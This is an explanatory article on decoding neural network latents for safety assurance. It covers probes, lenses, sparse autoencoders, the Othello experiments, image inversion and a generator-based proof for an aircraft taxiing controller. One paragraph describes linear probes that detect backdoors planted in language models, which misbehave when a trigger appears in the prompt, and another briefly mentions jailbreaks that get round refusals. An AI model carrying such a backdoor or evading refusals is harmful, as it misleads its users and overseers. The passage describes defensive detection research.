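# Latent representations in neural networks and whether decoders can make them interpretable for safety assurance

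## What latent representations are, and what it would mean to decode them

A neural network is a program that does arithmetic on lists of numbers, using settings (the weights) that are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Between input and output, each layer computes at least one more list of numbers, or vector. These intermediate vectors are the network's latent representations, or latents, and the latent space is the set of all values a latent can take. Distances and directions in that space may carry meaning. For example, the latents of two dog photographs may be close together, or a shift in one direction may correspond to a change from singular to plural. A decoder is a second model that maps a latent to something a person can read, such as an image, a label, a physical quantity or a sentence.

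AI safety researchers care about decoders because testing a network's outputs covers only the inputs someone thought to try. If latents were readable, researchers could check what the network computes on the way to an output, and perhaps catch a dangerous computation before it leads to dangerous behaviour. How well decoders can do this depends largely on what "decode" means, and people use the word loosely.

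### From a sentence to a vector

When a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) receives the words "The capital of France is", it cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer then computes an update to every vector and adds it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and ideally "Paris" scores highest. Halfway through the layers, the vector at "is" consists of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and all the later layers act on them. Training adjusted the model's weights to improve its predictions, and nobody chose what any of these numbers should mean.

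*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a good argument that the 1,207th number need not mean anything in particular. If you multiply every word vector by some invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights that next act on it by $M^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. The model's outputs stay the same, but the coordinates now hold different numbers. So if anything in such a space has a meaning, it is a direction, and a direction can involve all the coordinates at once. The exception is a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This gives the coordinate axes a special role, and people then call the coordinates neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and many respond to several unrelated things.

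Latents mostly encode properties of the input in early layers and information about the output in late ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this research, describes an image classifier whose early layers responded to edges and whose deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. It also describes single neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, line length and negation. Towards the end of a language model, the latents increasingly resemble its next prediction. In the middle layers, researchers have found intermediate steps of multi-step problems and signs of planning.

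A network can also discard information it does not need for its output. A network that names the animal in a photograph does not need the position of each blade of grass. If its earlier layers discard those positions, no decoder can recover them from the latent, and a decoder that draws the grass anyway has made them up. But latents still carry a lot of information that no later layer needs, because training does not force a network to remove it. A decoder can therefore also recover details that are irrelevant to the output.

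### Why latents are hard to read

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly small network trained on the board game Othello. The network computes 512 numbers per move at each of eight layers, or roughly a quarter of a million numbers over a full game. Examining them one at a time would not show what they represent, even if there were far fewer, because a single property usually spreads over many coordinates and each coordinate takes part in many properties.

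Superposition is a stranger difficulty: a latent can hold more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property that the network represents by a direction. Take a latent of two numbers and three features, A, B and C. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so set the three at 120 degrees to one another, like the spokes of a three-pointed star:

$$w_A = (1,\ 0), \quad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

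The latent is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the latent with that feature's direction, then setting negative results to zero.

| Features present | Latent | Dot products with A, B, C | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
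| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single feature perfectly. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength. Three together cancel to the zero vector, which is also the latent for no features, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart. The scheme is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have much more room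 than the plane because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Even so, superposition does not guarantee that every feature is represented. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of toy network, describes a partial regime in which directions already overlap but some features are still left out.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, despite how freely the term is used. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

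All of this assumes that features are directions. The survey lists counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations. Whether a representation counts as nonlinear also depends partly on which quantity one looks for. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two bodies. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law needs. Testing for the wrong quantity will give a poor result, and one may learn very little about the network from it.

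### Kinds of decoder

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict one chosen property from a latent. A linear probe multiplies the latent $h$ by a learned matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into probabilities. Training a probe requires examples labelled with the chosen property, and the probe predicts only that property.

An image decoder is a network that turns a latent back into a picture. It has to fill every pixel, so where the latent lacks a detail, the decoder supplies one that fits the pictures it was trained on.

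The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, projects a latent onto the vocabulary. It computes $W_U h_\ell$, applying to layer $\ell$ the matrix $W_U$ that a language model normally uses to score tokens after its last layer. Given the sequence A B C A B, a twelve-layer model might have C among its top twenty candidates at layer 6 and in first place by the end. However, the format of the middle layers can differ from that of the last layer, and the projection is then garbled. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by matching the model's final prediction, but this shows the computation's result and hides the intermediate steps. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect that a change in the latent has on the final layer.

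Sparse autoencoders rewrite a latent as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with nearly all the $\alpha_i$ equal to zero. Researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance, which makes the method attractive for finding unexpected ones, but they do have to name the directions afterwards, often with a language model that inspects the texts on which each one is active. These labels deserve some suspicion, because Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a finding that such labels can score well even on random structure.

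Text decoders use a language model to put a latent into words. Patchscopes (2024) needs no extra training. It takes a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", swaps in the latent at the question mark and lets the model continue the pattern. LatentQA trains the model to answer questions about latents, and natural language autoencoders add a second model that rebuilds the latent from the description. Text decoders are the most convenient of these tools and probably the easiest to be fooled by. A decoder may recover the original input text from the latent and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Barez and colleagues describe this shortcut as severe and prevalent in existing systems.

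### Decodable and used

Joshi and colleagues consider a probe on the middle layers of a language model that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. If $y$ stands for refusal and $h$ for the latent, an accurate probe establishes that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, so refusal can be decoded from the latent. It does not establish that the model refuses *because of* what the latent encodes, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that produces both the pattern in the latent and the refusal.

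A stronger test is to replace the latent with a chosen value, leave the rest of the computation alone and see whether refusals change. If they do, the latent matters for the prompts tested, but this does not establish that it is *the* refusal mechanism or show how the model will respond to a new jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals). Another intervention removes the component of the latent that lies along the probe's direction. If behaviour then suffers, the network was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

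For some purposes decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built simple linear probes to detect a planted backdoor in language models, which makes them misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). A probe used as an alarm has to go off at the right times, and why the latents differ matters less unless someone wants to use the probe on a different model.

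### The Othello experiments

The Othello network remains the clearest case in which researchers could test both whether information can be decoded from a network and whether the network uses it. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without giving it the rules or the board. On games it had never seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot account for this, because a network trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

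A two-layer probe could decode the state of each board square from the latents, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the latents step by step until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, then let the computation continue. The predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the same board. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which statistics memorised from legal games can hardly explain.

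Linear probes did badly in this study, with error rates that never fell below 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network codes squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained on those labels got 99.6% of squares right, against 75.0% with black and white. The code for "black" swaps with every move, so a single linear probe cannot follow it, but a two-layer probe can compute the swap. The original decoder was therefore probably doing part of the computation. Edits also became simpler, since adding one vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

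Later work supports the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the linear code even in a single-layer network, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds further structure in the code, with squares and colours as separate components.

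The board may explain only part of the network's play. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. They guess that a cruder rule is enough once few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still changes the moves at that stage, so the network seems to have both methods. The 99.6% figure is the accuracy per square, and a board has 64 squares. If the errors were independent, about one board in four would contain a mistake.

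In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took networks already trained on Othello and trained them further on small datasets with random labels that depended only on the board. A network that organises games by board should give two games the same label if they reach the same position, and should often label different positions differently. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on labelling the same position consistently, no better than one trained on the new task from scratch (0.71). It scored worse on distinguishing different positions (0.62 against 0.84), and tended to give the same label to boards that allow the same moves. When the researchers trained such a network to output the board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the right set of legal moves.

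The network was trained to name legal moves, so it keeps enough of the board to do that and discards the rest. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because they concern the original task. But the claim that the network has a board inside supports fewer predictions about new tasks than one would like.

### When the probe learns the answer by itself

A strong enough decoder can learn the task on its own, using the latent only as input. The two-layer Othello probe is a mild instance of this general worry. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it. They used probes that label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags, based on latents from ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. Grammar doesn't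 help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise which tag goes with each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could learn nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

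Later researchers have been less sure of the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, which suggested that it was the least selective of the methods compared, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The measure's weakness is its assumption that a latent cannot encode a random task, so that all the control accuracy comes from the probe. Latents do encode which word they came from, and that makes a lookup table easy to learn. In 2020, Voita and Titov suggested measuring how *easily* a probe can extract a property, with a penalty for the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues reported a more alarming result in 2025, showing that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever algorithm a researcher hopes to find. This is a much greater concern for text decoders, which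 are entire language models, than for a probe with one hidden layer.

Researchers still use adapted forms of this idea, designing each control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a latent from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among latents from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other (where 1 is a perfect score).

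### What safety assurance asks for

Safety assurance means building justified confidence, from evidence and argument, that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended use. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes this from good prediction by world models, which are networks that predict how their surroundings will change. Such a network may learn that collisions go with poor visibility, but an engineer who has to vouch for a driverless car needs to know how a drop in visibility or a degraded sensor would affect safety, and whether the assumptions behind the original tests would still hold. Similarly, finding a probe that predicts refusal is different from finding an edit that changes it.

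Anyone who offers a decoder's output as assurance evidence therefore has to explain what the latent encodes, what the decoder adds, how the output was checked, and which safety claim follows (for example, that a hazard is absent, or only that a monitor will catch it). Checking is easy for a model trained on Othello, because a few lines of code compute the true board. No program does this for the content of a language model's latents, so researchers check indirectly. They plant a known secret in a model and see whether the decoder finds it, or they edit the latent and see whether behaviour changes as the decoded description predicts.

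## Rebuilding images from a network's internal features

Researchers first tried to decode the latents of large networks on image classifiers, where the result looks easy to check by comparing the decoded picture with the original. The task, called feature inversion, is to recover an image $x$ from the latent $z$ that a network computed for it. An exact inverse usually does not exist, because many images produce the same or nearly the same latent, so an inversion method has to return one of those images or some mixture of them.

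### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, began with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network computed almost the same latent as it had for the original photograph. In simplified form, their method looks for the image that minimises

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - z\|^2}{\|z\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the latent of the candidate image, $R$ penalises features that are rare in photographs, such as abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. They applied it to 100 photographs at each of the 20 processing steps of a close copy of AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs.

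The method recovered nearly the whole photograph from the first few layers. Images rebuilt from the rest of the convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, were also faithful but became fuzzier with depth. The last layers combine information from the entire image, and from these the method produced similar parts in different arrangements. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at various positions and sizes.

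Oddly, the final layer had the lowest error, 8.5%. This error measures the distance between latents rather than between pictures, so it means only that the search found *an* image with the right latent. When the researchers made the penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3% but the images barely resembled photographs, so the natural look had come largely from $R$.

### Training a network to draw the image

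Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on pairs of latents and photographs, minimising the squared difference between the decoder's output and the original pixels. The reconstructions were blurrier for deeper layers, but even the final layer's 1,000 class scores were enough to recover the colours and rough positions of objects. When they changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, the decoder recovered the new hue from the scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero hardly changed the results, so most of this information was in the small scores for the other classes.

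Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same deep layers are sharper, but they lose colour and position completely. Anyone who saw only those pictures would conclude that the network discards colour. Colour probably has only a small effect on these latents, so a search can match them closely even with the wrong colours, while a decoder trained on many examples learns to detect the faint but consistent signal.

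The trained decoders had the opposite fault of adding things. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG and SIFT, two hand-designed image descriptions, which they computed from greyscale images. The descriptions contain no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly. They left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Decoders for AlexNet's top layers even produced somewhat realistic images from randomly generated latents.

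### Decoders for frozen encoders

The recent revival of this work comes mostly from image generation. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze existing image encoders and trained only a decoder, so that an image generator could work in a latent space that already organises pictures by content. The training penalised differences between the reconstruction and the original, both in their pixels and in the features another network computed from them. It was also adversarial, with a further network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs and the decoder trained to produce reconstructions which that network would classify as real.

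The reconstructions were scored by rFID, which compares their overall statistics with those of the originals (lower is better). Those from the encoders DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE scored 0.49, 0.53 and 0.16, all better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, a standard autoencoder trained specifically for reconstruction. However, rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so the score would stay the same if every photograph were paired with the wrong reconstruction.

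PSNR does compare the pairs pixel by pixel. It is measured in decibels, and higher is better. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both scores for a newer encoder, DINOv3-L. Decoding its last layer alone gave an rFID of 0.60 and a PSNR of 18.93 dB, or a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range. Decoding the sum of the last 23 layers' outputs gave an rFID of 0.18 and a PSNR of 27.03 dB, or an error of about 4.5%. The early layers contain fine detail that the last layer lacks. When the researchers used last-layer latents to predict video for navigation, the number of windows in the scene could change between frames a quarter of a second apart.

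PSNR and rFID can also move in opposite directions. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only how they trained the decoder, keeping the encoder and the 23-layer latent fixed. PSNR improved from 27.04 to 27.52 dB, meaning the reconstructions were closer to their originals, but rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42, meaning that as a set they were less like real photographs.

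### A traffic light that has lost its colour

Realism and accuracy come apart because a decoder's training objective determines how it fills in what the latent lacks. For squared error this is a short calculation. If the decoder outputs the picture $a$ for a latent $z$, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-a\|^2 \mid z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\|^2 \mid z\right] + \|a-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\|^2$$

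The decoder controls only the last term, which is zero when $a = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$, the average of all images that share the latent. This averaging is why *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) describes such reconstructions as over-smoothed. A generative decoder instead draws a sample from $p(x \mid z)$, the distribution of images that share the latent.

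Suppose a latent records that a street scene contains a lit traffic light but retains no information about its colour, and that 70% of such lights in the training data are green and 30% are red. For simplicity, suppose also that the light is a single lamp whose RGB value is (0, 1, 0) when green and (1, 0, 0) when red.

| Decoder | Lamp in the picture | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$ | (0.3, 0.7, 0), a murky mixture | 0.42 |
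| Most common colour | always green | 0.60 |
| Sample from $p(x \mid z)$ | green in 70% of samples, red in 30% | 0.84 |

The sharp pictures have the larger errors. Samples show the wrong colour 42% of the time, and you can't tell this from any single sample, whereas the murky lamp looks wrong. In all three cases the colour came from the training data, not the latent. Representation autoencoders return one fixed picture per latent, so running them again would not reveal the problem either. With a decoder that samples, you can draw many pictures from the same latent and see what varies.

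Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, used samples from a decoder to examine what a classifier's latent retains. Their decoder generates an image one pixel at a time, conditioning each pixel on the latent and the pixels already generated. One of their classifiers recognised handwritten digits that had been shifted and rotated, using a pooling step that discards location. A decoder trained with squared error produced little more than a blur for this classifier, because averaging over the possible positions smears everything else too. The samples showed digits in different places but with the original rotation and handwriting style, so the latent had lost the position and kept the rest.

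One way to check a decoded picture is to pass it back through the classifier and compare its latent with the original. Nash and colleagues did this for three image datasets. At the deepest hidden layer, a random sample's latent was on average further from the original than the nearest training image's latent was, so the decoded pictures did not quite fit. This check can detect pictures that conflict with the latent, but not an invented traffic light colour, because the red and green scenes are assumed to have the same latent.

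### Why good reconstruction does not label the axes

Suppose now that nothing is missing and a decoder $D$ rebuilds every image perfectly from two numbers, with $z_1$ encoding an object's size and $z_2$ its brightness. Rotate the latent by 45 degrees:

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A new decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies $D$ produces exactly the same images, but each rotated coordinate mixes size and brightness. Reconstruction quality therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over the other. This is the same argument as the one about invertible matrices inside a language model.

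People once hoped that a suitable training objective would make the axes meaningful without labels. The goal was a disentangled representation, in which each factor of variation, such as size or brightness, affects only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any latent with at least two coordinates that are statistically independent, so that its density is a product $\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

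$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every new coordinate therefore depends on every old one. For normally distributed latents, $f$ can be a simple rotation, but the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. Both versions of the latent generate the same distribution of images, so a training method that has only the images cannot identify the right one.

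A theorem about arbitrary data might not matter much in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models: six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remainder was due to the random seed. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models. When settings chosen on one dataset and measure were applied to a different dataset and measure, they did at least as well as a random choice in 54.9% of trials, which is little better than chance.

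Locatello and colleagues themselves note that one can get around this problem by adding assumptions or information. The simplest addition is labels for the factors. Interventions, known groupings of images and the order of frames in a video may also help. For example, two photographs might show the same object under a dim lamp and a bright one. Only $z_2$ changes with the original axes, but both coordinates change with the rotated axes, so this pair of photographs rules out the rotation. Assumptions about the mixing can also be enough. A classical result shows that independent, non-Gaussian signals can be recovered if they are mixed linearly. No such general guarantee exists for nonlinear mixing, and image networks are highly nonlinear. So even a perfect reconstruction from DINOv3 would not show an engineer which direction encodes brightness, and she would have to vary the brightness and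 see how the latent changes.

### What a decoded image does establish

Decoding still puts a lower bound on what a latent retains. The amount is the mutual information $I(x;z)$, the reduction in uncertainty about the image that comes from having the latent. If $H$ denotes entropy (uncertainty, here in bits) and $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the decoder has learned, then

$$I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x \mid z) \;\geq\; H(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(x \mid z)\right]$$

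The last term is the average number of bits the decoder needs to specify the true image, and a poor decoder can only make it larger. Computing the bound therefore requires comparing this decoder with one that does not receive the latent, which supplies the estimate of $H(x)$.

In the traffic light example, a decoder without the latent can learn the 70/30 split, and its loss on the colour then averages 0.88 bits. A decoder whose latent no longer contains the colour has the same loss, so the gain is zero, even if the green lights it draws look convincing. If another latent let the decoder give the true colour a probability of 95% every time, the loss would be 0.07 bits and the gain 0.81 bits.

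The comparison decoder also has to be good. One that wrongly assumed a 50/50 split would need a full bit, and the colourless latent would seem to contain 0.12 bits of information. Nash and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing latents with one another, so that $H(x)$ cancels. On the shifted digits, the network with the pooling step scored about 4.5 nats (6.4 bits) lower than the same network without it, which is roughly the information needed to single out one of 90 equally likely positions.

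This measure also counts anything the decoder can infer. Greyscale features of a lawn carry information about its colour because grass is usually green, so a decoder would gain bits from them but still get a brown lawn wrong. For assurance, the decoder is therefore worth testing separately on unusual cases, since an average over ordinary scenes can hide the failures that matter.

A failed reconstruction is much weaker evidence about what a latent contains than a successful one. When Du and colleagues left a single early layer out of the 23-layer average, their standard decoder lost up to 3 dB of PSNR, while a decoder trained on random subsets of the layers lost less than 0.5 dB. Most of the information was therefore still in the latent, but the standard decoder had not learned to use it. If a decoder can redraw people's faces from stored latents, those latents are not anonymous, but a company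 cannot establish anonymity by showing that its own decoder fails.

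## Verifying an aircraft taxiing controller with an image generator

A decoder can also form part of a mathematical proof. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses one to prove that a neural network would keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The network steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan at 5 metres per second, using pictures from a camera on the right wing. Safety is easy to define using the crosstrack position $p$ (the distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error $\theta$ (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway). The aircraft must stay between the runway's edges, at $p = \pm 10$. But the network receives a greyscale image of 8×16 pixels instead of these two numbers, and nobody can write down which 128-pixel images show a runway, let alone the aircraft's position for each one.

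One way around this is to take real images and allow a little noise in every pixel. Katz and colleagues point out that this leaves out lighting changes and skid marks, which affect many pixels together, so they trained a decoder to generate the images instead. Its inputs are readable quantities, position and heading, and unlike the decoders described so far, it doesn't decode anything from the network under study. The proof doesn't require interpreting the controller's own latents, because it concerns only how the controller steers.

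### Joining the generator to the controller

The decoder is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It takes the state $s = (p, \theta)$ and two random numbers $z = (z_1, z_2)$, called latent variables, as input. The latent variables must account for all differences between images taken from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. The training data consisted of 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all taken on one 200-metre stretch of runway.

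The problem also had to be small enough for verification tools. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that the original pictures were 200×360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers, before the reduction to 128. Katz and colleagues also trained a smaller, simpler network to copy the first generator's images, and used the copy in the proof. When they trained the small network directly as a GAN, it seemed to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on that version would not have covered views with a dash.

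The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the researchers joined the two into a single network that estimates position and heading, $(\hat p, \hat\theta)$, from four numbers. A fixed rule converts the estimate into a steering angle in degrees, $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$. The researchers divided the state space into 128×128 = 16,384 rectangular cells. For each cell, a verification algorithm computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ between −0.8 and 0.8. The algorithm passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, computes a region that must contain every possible output, and splits the set wherever that region is too loose. This guarantees that the results cover every input in the set, which testing any number of sample images could not do.

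The aircraft then moves according to

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_t$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels (also 5 metres) and $\Delta t$ is the time step.

### One step in numbers

Suppose a cell has $p$ between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and $\theta$ between 1.0° and 1.5°, and the time step is one second, which is long enough to make the changes visible. If the controller estimated every state perfectly, the steering rule would give angles between −2.29° and −1.92°. But its estimates vary with the image, so suppose the algorithm finds steering angles from −3.0° to −1.2° over all the images the generator can produce for this cell.

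The largest possible next position combines the largest position with the largest heading error, giving 2.2 + 5 sin 1.5° ≈ 2.33 metres. The smallest is 2.0 + 5 sin 1.0° ≈ 2.09 metres. Since $v/L = 1$ and the tangent of a small angle is close to the angle, the next heading error is between 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0° and 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3°.

The range of headings has grown from 0.5° to 2.3°. Some of this growth is an artefact, because the calculation pairs the largest heading error with the weakest steering even if no single state has both. The method then treats every grid cell that the new box touches as reachable, which enlarges the set further. Both errors only add states, so the computed set still contains every state the aircraft could reach, plus some that it couldn't. If the set stays on the runway, so does the aircraft, but if the set crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive.

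### What the proof covers

Repeating this step from cell to cell gives the reachable trajectories. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards. In those cases it probably does leave the runway, because it has no time to turn.

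They also proved that, from any start on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the controller brings the aircraft into a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and keeps it there. Some of these aircraft could still leave the runway first. By the equations above, an aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10° outwards would drift about 0.4 metres off before it came back, even with perfect estimates. Katz and colleagues do not report how long the computations took.

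Let $G$ be the generator, $C$ the controller with its steering rule, and $f$ the equations of motion. The runway theorem is that for every start in a safe cell, and every choice of $z_t$ within the bounds at every step, the trajectory

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ C(G(s_t, z_t))\big)$$

satisfies $|p_t| \leq 10$ throughout. The real camera appears nowhere in this statement. The theorem also takes $f$ to be exact, with no wind or slipping tyres.

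Invented detail, the main worry with reconstructed photographs, does little harm here. If the generator produces images that no camera would take, the proof has to cover more images than necessary, and at worst it fails. It is more dangerous if the generator cannot produce a real view. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work, so the theorem does not cover a wet runway at dusk. They also narrowed the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced artefacts near the extremes. This sensible restriction also shrank the set of images that the theorem covers.

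To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues used the verification algorithm to find the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. Even the worst match for the version used in the proof differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This test is good at revealing whole kinds of view that a generator has missed, and it exposed the missing dashes in the rejected version. But it does not bound the controller's error, because it covers only the training images and a neural network's output can change a lot when its input changes slightly. They suggest adding pixel noise to the generated images in the proof, which would cover any real image within the chosen distance of a generated one but would make the sets looser.

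### Removing the random inputs

The latent variables have no physical meaning, so their range from −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to any known range of lighting or weather. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* that such proofs give no guarantee about the physical world. Members of the same group then removed the variables. In *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, which they call a deterministic world model, to draw exactly one image for each physical state.

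Random latent variables loosen the bounds because the verifier has to account for all their possible values. In a GAN that drew a pendulum, changing $z$ could move the pendulum in the image even when the state stayed the same. The set of possible images therefore spread the pendulum over many pixels, and background pixels that should have been zero could take values of 5 to 10. This widens the range of possible control actions, and the excess accumulates at every step.

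Geng and colleagues trained their decoder to match the real pixels and also to make the controller act as it would on the real image. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\|\hat I - I\|^2 + \lambda\,\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\|^2$$

where $I$ is the real image, $\hat I$ the decoded one and $\lambda$ a weight. An error in the sky matters little to the proof if the controller ignores the sky. The drawback is that the decoder is fitted to one controller, and an engineer who changes the controller probably has to retrain it.

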